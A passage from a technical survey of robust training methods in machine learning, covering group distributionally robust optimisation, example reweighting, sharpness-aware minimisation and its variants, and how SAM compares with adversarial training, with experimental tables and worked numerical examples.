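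The objection is weaker if the predicted probabilities matter, as in a medical risk score, because a different loss can then rank models differently. Levy and colleagues found that the benefits appeared mainly in the logarithmic loss and less in accuracy. The proof also fails if all members of a group must share the same weight. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10% and 30% on two equally large groups, and another has 22% on both. The first has a lower average error, 20%, but a higher worst-group error.

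Hu and colleagues therefore propose reweighting whole groups. They tested linear models with a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.5, using either classes or subclasses as the groups. The table gives error rates, first on the original mix of groups and then on the worst mix within the limit.

| Data set and groups | Training | Original mix | Worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% |
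| | Reweighted examples | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| | Reweighted groups | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Satimage, classes | Ordinary | 25.2% | 39.5% |
| | Reweighted examples | 30.8% | 47.9% |
| | Reweighted groups | 32.2% | 39.6% |
| MNIST, subclasses | Ordinary | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| | Reweighted examples | 13.7% | 23.2% |
| | Reweighted groups | 17.3% | 19.9% |

Reweighting individual examples raised the error on the original mix in all 12 comparisons. Reweighting groups usually lowered the error on the worst mix but noticeably raised it on the original one. On Satimage, using classes as groups raised the error on the original mix without lowering it on the worst one, but using subclasses lowered the error on the worst mix from 62.1% to 50.5%.

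### Networks that fit every group

Large networks can also classify every training example correctly with almost no loss. Every group's training loss is then near zero, and so is any weighted average of the losses, so the ordinary and robust objectives are both near zero. An adversary that moves inputs avoids this problem because it can search for high losses between the training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues studied this with three data sets in which a misleading feature usually occurs with the label. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, but only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, which has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the first implies, contradicts or is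 neutral towards the second. Words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction, and the smallest group is 1,521 implied sentences that contain such words. They used ResNet50 networks for the images and BERT, a language model, for the text.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
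| Ordinary, strong penalty on parameters | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on parameters | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO brought a clear gain only on Waterbirds. A strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters, with a coefficient of 0.1 or 1.0 instead of the usual 0.0001, stopped the networks from fitting all the training data, as did ending training after a few epochs. The networks then had to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. Ordinary training lost accuracy on the small groups, whereas group DRO kept it high. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. With early stopping, the average accuracy of group DRO was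 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of ordinary training.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant tuned on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 5,600. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

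A simpler alternative is to sample all groups equally often. After tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Equal sampling therefore achieves most of group DRO's gain over ordinary training on these two data sets. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why example weights matter so little once a model fits all its training data. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared error, every gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameter vector θ. The weights affect only the size of these multiples. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0,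 1, 1), with targets 1 and 2, and training starts at θ = (0, 0, 0). Then θ always has the form (a, b, b). Many parameter vectors fit both targets, including (1, 2, 0), but only (1, 1, 1) has this form, so any weighting that reaches zero loss must end at (1, 1, 1). To check the result, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

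The result extends to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, and weak regularisation does not change it. The theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the example weights settle at positive values. Real networks are narrower and are trained for less time, which may explain why group DRO helped on Waterbirds even with standard settings. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis-length treatment of how networks learn representations, repeats the conclusion that reweighting cannot improve on ordinary training in this regime.

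### Outliers and wrong labels

Reweighting favours examples with high losses, and a wrong label is a common cause of a high loss. If the last of the four examples is mislabelled, a temperature of 1 puts two thirds of the weight on a wrong label.

In 2021, Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using a small network and 5,049 training examples. Training with CVaR or the chi-square ball gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst demographic group. Accuracy also fluctuated while the training loss fell steadily, which suggests that the optimiser was not the problem. After five rounds of removing the 200 examples with the highest losses, robust training became stable and accurate. This is weak evidence on its own, because the procedure may also have removed correct but difficult examples. Stronger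 evidence came from flipping 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected ordinary training but badly damaged both robust methods.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-square ball to the rest. With ε = 0.25, DORO drops the example with loss 2.0 from the four, and the CVaR of the worst third of the remainder is 0.3. DORO improved both accuracy and stability on COMPAS. The trainer has to guess ε, which should be at least the true share of bad examples. But a high loss may also mean that an example belongs to a rare group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so an ε of 5% could discard the images that robust training should protect.

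Another reply is to reverse the weighting, so that examples with high loss get less weight. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites work in which a negative temperature t made models resistant to corrupted data. At t = −1, the example with a loss of 2.0 gets a weight of only 0.05. This protects against bad labels but no longer protects difficult groups.

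*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) sets two requirements for a method that handles both outliers and distribution shift. Without outliers, the method should reduce to standard distributionally robust optimisation, and without a shift, to standard learning with outliers. The paper's formulation meets both requirements, whereas many earlier methods that combine the two lack guarantees that they can be solved efficiently. Group labels are a more practical defence, because a few wrong labels have little effect on the average loss of a large group.

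### Adaptive optimisers

Most methods for finding worst-case weights use plain gradient steps for θ, while deep learning usually relies on Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, combine the two in an optimiser called ALSO. It assigns weights to examples or to groups and charges a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from chosen starting weights. Each step works on an ordinary batch:

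1. Multiply each example's gradient by the weight of its group.
2. Extrapolate from the previous step, using twice the new gradient minus the old one. If a gradient falls from 3 to 2, the update uses 1. This dampens the oscillations that often occur when one side minimises and the other maximises.
3. Update θ with Adam.
4. Raise the weights of groups with high losses by a multiplicative update, which also pulls all weights back towards their starting values.

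Feoktistov and colleagues prefer to update the example weights gradually rather than use the exact worst-case weights, because a high loss early in training may only mean that the network has not learned the example yet. They prove convergence to points with small gradients for non-convex losses, which the theorem for group DRO does not cover.

On 14 tabular data sets, many with shifts between training and test data, ALSO had the best average result on 11. The margins were often small. Compared with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, ALSO reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.4602 to 0.4495 on California house prices, but only from 0.7442 to 0.7437 on a data set from Microsoft. An image test used CIFAR-10, divided into two classes, with most of the second removed from the training data. ALSO outperformed the other methods, most clearly when one class was at least 30 times as large as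 the other. These tests measure performance on a whole test set, so they provide little evidence about performance on the worst group.

The group version also differs from group DRO in that its objective multiplies each weight by the group's total loss rather than its average loss. Suppose a group of 90 examples has an average loss of 0.2 and a group of 10 has an average loss of 0.9. The totals are 18 and 9, so from equal starting weights the update favours the large group, even though its average loss is lower. Protecting small groups would require changing the starting weights or rescaling the losses.

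### Language models

For a language model, the groups can be sources of text, such as code, books and conversations, and the group weights can determine how much of each source the model trains on. Fitting every group perfectly is less of a problem here because a text usually has several possible continuations, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between groups arise naturally in generative models.

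But some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the model is. Suppose the loss per word is 1.2 on code and 3.0 on conversations. With equal starting weights and ν = 1, one group DRO update gives conversations a weight of 0.86. If a well-trained reference model has losses of 0.9 and 2.9, most of the loss on conversations is unavoidable. Subtracting the reference losses leaves 0.3 for code and 0.1 for conversations, and the same update gives code the larger weight, 0.55. The result then depends on the reference model, which may predict a neglected source poorly.

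In preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, the groups can be populations of users. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the other 20% prefer B, and the model cannot tell which group a user belongs to. Ordinary training gives A a probability of 0.8, with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO gives both answers a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 for everyone. The average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69, so choosing between the methods is partly an ethical decision. Reweighting individual pairs would be riskier, because pairs on which someone clicked the wrong answer also have a high loss and would get more weight.

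## Searching over network parameters: sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) leaves the training data unchanged and perturbs the network's parameters. Write F(θ) for the average training loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed to solve

minimise over θ the maximum of F(θ + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ r

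together with the usual penalty on the squared size of θ. They call the difference between this maximum and F(θ) the sharpness at θ.

Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 1. Moving a distance r from a minimum raises the loss by the curvature times r²/2. For r = 0.05, the worst nearby losses are 0.225 and 0.121. The first minimum is therefore better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under SAM's.

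Foret and colleagues wanted better accuracy on new data from the same source, not resistance to attacks. They prove that, with high probability and under a technical condition, the population loss is at most

the maximum of F(θ + v) over ‖v‖ ≤ r, plus h(‖θ‖²/r²)

where h is an increasing function. A smaller radius lowers the first term but raises the second. In training, they replace h with the ordinary penalty on θ, because the exact form of h depends on details of the proof. The bound therefore motivates SAM but does not guarantee that a network trained with it will generalise well.

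### The two-gradient step

SAM finds its perturbation in the same way as the fast gradient method finds an adversarial input. It treats the loss as linear around θ. If g is the gradient of F, the most harmful move of length r is then r · g/‖g‖. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ on the current batch.
2. Move to θ + r · g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ there, on the same batch.
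4. Go back to θ and update it: θ ← θ − learning rate · g′.

The perturbation depends on θ, so the exact derivative has another term containing second derivatives of the loss. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time, and in a first experiment the results were worse when they kept it. If the perturbation were the exact maximiser, Danskin's theorem would justify leaving the term out.

For the loss (10θ₁² + θ₂²)/2, the gradient at θ = (0.1, 1) is (1, 1). With r = 0.05, SAM's first move adds 0.035 to each parameter, and the gradient at the new point is (1.35, 1.04). SAM therefore takes a larger step than ordinary training in the sharply curved direction and nearly the same step in the flatter one. For small r, the step follows the gradient of F(θ) + r‖g‖, so SAM approximately penalises the size of the gradient with respect to the parameters.

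SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Several variants reduce this by computing the extra gradient only once every few steps, or by alternating between SAM and ordinary training. Foret and colleagues tried radii from 0.01 to 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default.

### One perturbation for each batch

The objective has a single perturbation for the whole training set, but in practice each batch gets its own. When several processors share a batch, each often computes a separate perturbation for its part. The method then minimises the average of many maxima, one for each group of m examples. Foret and colleagues call the corresponding measure m-sharpness.

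The two objectives can differ a great deal. Suppose two examples have losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2, and θ = 0. With r = 0.1, a shared perturbation raises the average loss only from 0.5 to 0.505, because it raises one loss while lowering the other. With separate perturbations, both losses rise to 0.605. Small batches strengthen SAM's adversary because it no longer has to find one perturbation for all the examples, whereas they weakened the adversaries in earlier sections, which could no longer shift budget or example weight between batches.

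Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 better accuracy on new data. However, in *VASSO*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025) trained a translation model whose quality fell as the groups became smaller, even after they tuned the radius.

They also point out that a perturbation chosen to harm one batch can lower the loss on another. Gradients from single batches are very noisy. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, their signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.01 and 0.1. To make the perturbation more stable, they compute it from a moving average of gradients over many batches.

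One experiment computed the perturbation on one random batch and the second gradient on another of the same size. SAM's advantage over ordinary training almost disappeared. Both batches give equally good estimates of the gradient on the full training set, so the change should have made little difference if SAM worked by reducing the sharpness of the full training loss. In these networks, the benefit seems to depend on using the same examples for the perturbation and the update. Adding random noise to the perturbation also reduced accuracy, so noise alone does not explain why small groups can help.

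Li, Zhang and Giannakis prove that SAM reaches points with small gradients at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent if the perturbation length r shrinks as the number of steps grows. Their theorem holds for any perturbation of that length, including a useless one, so convergence theory does not show which perturbation is best.

### Results on images

In the original experiments, Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training on image classifiers that earlier researchers had tuned heavily. In the CIFAR runs from scratch, they gave ordinary training twice as many epochs as SAM to make up for the second gradient SAM computes at each step.

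| Test error | Ordinary | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2 | 11.8% | 11.4% |

Several of these results were records at the time. The gain was smallest for networks that already had strong regularisation or extensive pretraining. Increasing training from 200 to 400 epochs raised ResNet-152's error from 20.3% to 20.9% with the ordinary method, but lowered it from 18.5% to 18.4% with SAM.

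SAM improved accuracy most when some training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 84.8% with ordinary training and 95.1% with SAM. When they changed 80%, the accuracies were 26.2% and 77.9%. Reweighting examples by their loss lowers accuracy in this setting, because it concentrates training on the mislabelled examples.

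### Language models

Plain SAM does not carry over well to language modelling. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next token of web text. SAM usually gave a higher validation loss than AdamW throughout training, even though each SAM step took twice the computation.

They trace the problem to the two factors that make up the gradient: how much the network's scores change with θ, and how much the loss changes with the scores. SAM can reduce sharpness through either factor. In image classifiers, both contributed about equally for most of training, but in language models nearly all the effect came through the second. Making the network overconfident can reduce this part of the sharpness. If a token has probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to its score is p(1 − p),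 which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. The curvature falls in the same way if the network is confident about the wrong token.

Their alternative, Functional-SAM, computes the first factor at the perturbed parameters and the second at the original ones, so it does not reward overconfidence. A further change scales the perturbation the way AdamW scales its updates. Together, the two changes gave a lower validation loss than AdamW at several model sizes, including a billion parameters. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW used only about half as much computation.

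SAM may be more useful for what happens to a language model after pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model loses when someone fine-tunes it or stores its parameters with fewer bits. Both operations change θ, so the perturbation is one that the model will actually undergo. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ, the loss on the original data rises by roughly

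½ · ‖Δ‖² · (curvature in the direction of Δ)

and a flatter model should therefore forget less.

They first trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters. SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or slightly worse. But after both 60-million-parameter models had learned a set of computer code equally well, the loss on the original data had risen by about 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM also forgot less when the models compared had the same pretraining loss, so slower training alone does not explain the difference.

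A larger test used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued its training on 50 billion more, with and without SAM. The SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks and the ordinary version 43.2. The SAM version then lost 22% to 35% less benchmark performance than the ordinary version when fine-tuned on three data sets of mathematics and instructions, and 40% less when its parameters were reduced to 4 bits. On a fourth data set, about music, SAM did not reduce forgetting.

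Using SAM only for the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit in a smaller model and added about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues obtained similar benefits without SAM by raising the peak learning rate or shortening the final learning-rate decay. These changes need no second gradient, so they are the natural baseline for this use of SAM.

### A Wasserstein ball of networks

SAM's min-max form resembles distributionally robust optimisation, but its objective contains no set of data distributions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, connect the two by considering distributions over networks. They start with a distribution Q from which one can draw parameters θ, and solve

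minimise over Q the maximum, over distributions Q′ within Wasserstein distance r of Q, of the average of F(θ′) for θ′ drawn from Q′

The training data stay fixed, and the adversary moves probability from one set of parameters to another.

If Q puts all its probability on a single θ, every transport plan must start there, so the Wasserstein distance of order p from Q to Q′ is the p-th root of the average of ‖θ′ − θ‖ᵖ over θ′ drawn from Q′. At infinite order, no probability may move farther than r, and a worst-case Q′ puts all of it on the point in the ball with the highest loss. The robust risk then equals SAM's objective.

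At a finite order, the adversary can move a small share of the probability further than r from θ, so it can raise the average loss above SAM's objective. Suppose that r = 0.05 and that the loss is 0 at distances below 1 from θ and 10 at distances of 1 or more. SAM's objective is 0, because SAM searches only within r of θ. An order-2 adversary can move 0.25% of the probability to distance 1, which raises the average loss to 0.025. An order-1 adversary can move 5%, which raises it to 0.5.

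For deep networks, the difference can be infinite. In a ten-layer network of rectified linear units without biases or normalisation, doubling every parameter multiplies the scores by 2¹⁰. In a direction that leads to a wrong answer on some training example, the cross-entropy eventually grows like the tenth power of the distance. At any order below 10, the adversary can therefore raise the average loss without limit by moving a smaller and smaller share of the probability farther and farther away. The same happens in linear regression with squared error at any order below 2.

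Recovering SAM therefore requires both starting from a single network and setting a hard limit on the distance of every move. Nguyen and colleagues impose this limit in their equivalence theorem by making the transport cost infinite for distances beyond r, as Bui and colleagues did to recover pointwise adversarial training.

### How much the equivalence explains

With a hard limit, the equivalence is an instance of a much more general fact. Tran (2026), in *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube*, states it for binary networks, whose parameters are all +1 or −1. Tran's version of SAM looks for the worst loss after flipping at most a fixed number of parameters, and this maximum is equal to

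the maximum, over distributions on the allowed settings, of the average loss

An average cannot exceed the largest value it includes, so the average over any distribution is at most the value at the worst setting. The distribution that puts all its probability on the worst setting reaches that value.

The argument works for any set and any function that has a maximum on it, so classical robust optimisation becomes "distributional" in the same way. Calling SAM distributionally robust optimisation is correct, but on its own it adds no new worst case, algorithm or guarantee. It also does not show that SAM protects against changes in the data, because every distribution in the set is over parameters. Tran presents it only as an equivalent perspective on an objective that has other justifications.

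Distributions matter more when Q contains several networks. At infinite order, the robust risk is the average of the members' separate SAM objectives, which implies training each member independently with SAM. At a finite order, the members would share a budget, as the inputs do in a distributional attack. Nguyen and colleagues derive their algorithm at infinite order, so its members do not share a budget.

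### The particle algorithm

To make the adversary spread its probability, Nguyen and colleagues add a reward for entropy. Instead of moving all the probability to the worst point, the adversary then draws θ′ from the ball around θ with a density proportional to exp(λF(θ′)), where a larger λ favours high losses more strongly. They approximate these draws with K perturbed copies of the network, called particles:

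1. For each particle, split the batch at random into two halves.
2. From θ, take a step of length r along the normalised gradient on the first half, and add a little Gaussian noise.
3. From there, take a second step along the normalised gradient on the other half, and add noise again.
4. Average the K gradients on the whole batch at the particles' final positions, and use the result to update θ.

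For an ensemble, the algorithm does this separately for each member. In a Bayesian neural network, each parameter has a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm perturbs the means of these distributions and updates them with the gradient at the perturbed network, but it updates the standard deviations with the ordinary gradient.

The table gives test accuracies. The baseline is SAM in the first three rows and a standard variational method in the last.

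| Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One WideResNet | 96.7 → 97.0% | 82.7 → 84.1% |
| Five ResNet10 networks | 95.4 → 95.4% | 77.7 → 79.1% |
| ResNet18, MobileNet and EfficientNet together | 93.8 → 94.8% | 76.4 → 78.3% |
| Bayesian ResNet10 | 80.5 → 81.3% | 54.4 → 55.3% |

The ensembles' confidence also became more accurate. Calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.136 to 0.043 for the five ResNet10 networks on CIFAR-100. The gains for the Bayesian ResNet10 were smaller than the baseline's variation between runs.

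These results are weak evidence for the distributional theory. The single-network experiments used only one particle, so each update involved a single perturbation, as in SAM. Two particles did better than one, but accuracy fell when Nguyen and colleagues added more. Their second step was also twice as long as the first, so a particle could end up 3r from θ even without noise, while the SAM baseline stayed within r. The improvement may come from the larger radius or the extra ascent step. A comparison with two-step SAM at the same total radius would help separate these explanations.

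### Tilted SAM and other variants

Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2025), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, replace SAM's maximum with an exponentially weighted average. Their objective is

(1/k) · log(average of exp(k · F(θ + v)))

where v is usually uniform over the ball of radius r. This is the smooth maximum from the discussion of Sinkhorn sets, with the tilt k as the inverse of the temperature. At k = 0, it is the average loss in the ball, and as k grows without limit, it approaches SAM's maximum.

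The objective also equals the maximum, over distributions of v on the ball, of the expected value of F(θ + v) minus 1/k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. The distributional description adds something here because, at finite k, the penalty prevents the worst distribution from concentrating on a single point. Its density is proportional to exp(k · F(θ + v)), as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues with λ = k.

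The averaging is meant to address two problems with SAM. SAM considers only the worst neighbour, so other neighbours may still have high losses. Its objective can also have kinks where the worst neighbour changes. The tilted objective is smooth at any finite k, although its curvature can grow in proportion to k.

Drawing v uniformly would be inefficient because most random neighbours have unremarkable losses. Li, Zhou and Bilmes instead start from three or five random points near θ and take one normalised gradient step of length r from each. They then average the resulting gradients with exponential weights. This procedure only roughly approximates the intended distribution, and some points may land outside the ball. It also needs more gradients per step than SAM, so they included a SAM run with the same running time.

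| Test accuracy or score | Ordinary | SAM | SAM, equal time | Tilted SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 71.39 | 76.52 | 77.40 | 77.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 73.22 | 78.44 | 80.22 | 80.85 |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, ResNet18 | 61.01 | 69.00 | 69.20 | 69.98 |
| GLUE language tasks, average | 77.15 | 77.56 | 77.59 | 78.01 |

Tilted SAM had the best result in every row, but on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, running standard SAM for longer gave more than two thirds of Tilted SAM's improvement over standard SAM.

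SAM's objective is the ordinary loss plus the sharpness, weighted equally. In another variant, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited* (Yue, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the sharpness by an adjustable factor. The paper gives the example of a two-parameter loss with a sharp minimum of 0.28 and a flat one of 0.36. From the same starting point, the method reached the sharp minimum with a factor of 1.5, as SAM did, and the flat one with a factor of 19.

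In binary networks, the main difficulty is choosing the shape of the perturbation ball. Training methods often store a continuous number for each parameter but use only its sign. If the stored number is 2.5, a SAM perturbation of 0.7 cannot change the sign, so it leaves the network unchanged. Tran's method therefore flips signs directly, choosing the flips that individually raise the loss most.

### Does flatness explain the gains?

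SAM usually finds flatter minima and usually improves accuracy on images, but it is less clear that the flatness causes the improvement. Much of the evidence that it does is correlational. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites the finding that training with larger batches increased both sharpness and error on new data. Foret and colleagues point to a comparison of 40 measures of network complexity, in which a sharpness-based measure correlated best with generalisation.

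Direct measurements of curvature fit this pattern. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the direction where it is greatest. In a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. In the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 experiments of Li, Zhou and Bilmes, it was 342 for ordinary training, 233 for SAM and 141 for tilted SAM, and accuracy rose in the same order. But these methods may change other properties of the network, and Li, Zhou and Bilmes describe the relation between sharpness and generalisation as an open problem.

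A basic objection is that sharpness depends on how the network is written down. The function a · max(0, b · x) is the same for a = b = 1 as for a = 10 and b = 0.1. At x = 1, raising b by 0.05 changes the output by 0.05 in the first version and by 0.5 in the second, so the second is much sharper even though both make identical predictions. One remedy, used in a variant called ASAM, is to measure each change relative to the size of the parameter, so that a 5% change in b has the same effect in both versions. Binary networks avoid the problem because their parameters cannot be rescaled.

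Measures that account for rescaling have restored some of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation, according to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025). But that study's own experiments found that sharper solutions can appear when networks generalise better. It attributes sharpness partly to the complexity of the function the network has to learn. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure that correlates strongly with generalisation, but also cites work that found no strong correlation for older measures in a range of modern networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can generalise poorly even on smooth, convex problems that have a perfect solution.

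Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested the causal claim more directly by training small transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they discover the general rule. SAM alone led to much flatter solutions, but the networks still memorised the examples without learning the rule. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, they learned the rule even without SAM. With both, they learned it in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone. Each SAM epoch takes about twice as much computation, so the largest overall saving was about half.

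Harwani explains this with two small networks that both fit the training data perfectly. One has a separate neuron for every training example, and the other has a neuron for each pattern that matters to the rule. In both, each example activates exactly one neuron with the same strength, so the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is identical. This measure of flatness therefore can't be used to tell memorising from learning the rule, but the size of the parameters can. With 20 inputs, 100 training examples and the simplest version of the rule network, the squared size of the parameters is 38,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the rule network.

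SAM can still affect how long training stays near the memorising solution. Harwani proves that, for a certain range of parameter sizes, ordinary gradient descent stays close to this solution while SAM moves away from it. Weight decay brings the parameters into that range, which would explain why SAM speeds up learning only when combined with weight decay. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the loss, and the networks are far simpler than those used in practice.

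Other explanations do not rely on flatness as the cause. Harwani cites analyses in which SAM penalises the gradient norm instead of the curvature, or favours solutions with few large parameters. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites work showing that SAM leads to low-rank features, meaning a network's internal representations vary in fewer independent directions.

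## How perturbing inputs and perturbing parameters compare

Adversarial training and SAM both update a network at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Adversarial training perturbs each input separately, while SAM perturbs the parameters, which all the examples share.

### The two penalties to first order

At a small radius, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus the radius times the norm of a gradient. Let aᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss with respect to its input, and bᵢ the gradient with respect to the parameters. With Euclidean norms, the two objectives are approximately

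adversarial training: average loss + δ · (average of ‖aᵢ‖)

SAM: average loss + r · ‖average of bᵢ‖

Adversarial training averages the norms of the individual gradients, while SAM takes the norm of the averaged gradient, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel only in SAM.

Take a logistic classifier with score θ·x, parameters θ = (2, 1) and two positive examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The slope of the logistic loss at margin m is −1/(1 + exp(m)). The input gradient is this slope times θ, and the parameter gradient is the slope times x.

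| Example | Margin | Slope | Norm of input gradient | Parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −0.119 | 0.267 | (−0.119, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.269 | 0.601 | (0, −0.269) |

The norms of the input gradients average 0.434, which is the penalty per unit of δ. The parameter gradients average to the vector (−0.060, −0.134), whose length, 0.147, is the penalty per unit of r. If each example had its own parameter perturbation, that penalty would be 0.194. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss rises by 0.047 for inputs and 0.015 for parameters, close to the predicted 0.043 and 0.015.

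δ and r are in different units, so the larger input penalty does not mean that adversarial training is three times as strong. Doubling every input and halving θ leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the penalties become 0.217 for inputs and 0.294 for parameters.

The parameter gradients can cancel completely. Suppose four examples all lie at x = 1, three of them positive and one negative. The best value of the single parameter is log 3, or 1.10. The parameter gradients are then −0.25 for each positive example and +0.75 for the negative one, so they sum to zero and SAM's first-order penalty disappears. The input penalty is still 0.412 per unit of δ. SAM's first-order penalty also disappears at any other minimum of the average loss, where only curvature contributes to SAM's penalty. In practice, SAM perturbs the parameters separately for each batch, so the cancellation is less complete.

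### When a parameter change can imitate an input change

A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W. Changing the input by u adds Wu to the result, and changing the matrix by V adds Vx. The two are equal if

V = (Wu)xᵀ/‖x‖²

so for a single example, some change to the first layer has exactly the same effect as any given change to the input. The gradients are linked too. The norm of an example's input gradient is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the norm of its gradient with respect to W, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector of length 1. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses this link to show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent already limits input gradients at the training examples. The limit is tighter with a high learning rate and small batches, and it requires inputs that are not too small and first-layer parameters that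 are not too large.

The imitation fails when the same V has to work for several examples. On another input x′, V adds Wu · (x·x′)/‖x‖², which is zero if x′ is perpendicular to x. Similar inputs with different labels are harder still. With θ = (2, 1) and δ = 0.1, an input attack lowers the score of a positive example by 0.224 and raises that of a negative one by the same amount. If the positive example is (1, 0) and the negative one is (1, 0.1), the only parameter change that produces both changes in score is (−0.224, 4.47), which is larger than θ itself and outside the region SAM searches at a small radius. Conversely, a change to a later layer may have an effect that no input perturbation can produce.

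### A simplified model of SAM's robustness

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue that SAM makes a model rely more on features that attackers cannot easily alter. They analyse a classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and they assume attacks do not affect it. Each of n weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where η is small. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by more than η can flip the sign of their means, so that they indicate the wrong label.

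A linear classifier gives each weak feature a coefficient of 1 and the strong feature a coefficient w. The most accurate choices are

ordinary training: w = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2η)

adversarial training in the max norm, with δ < η: w = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2(η − δ))

For p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, ordinary training gives w = 11. Adversarial training with δ = 0.05 doubles it to 22.

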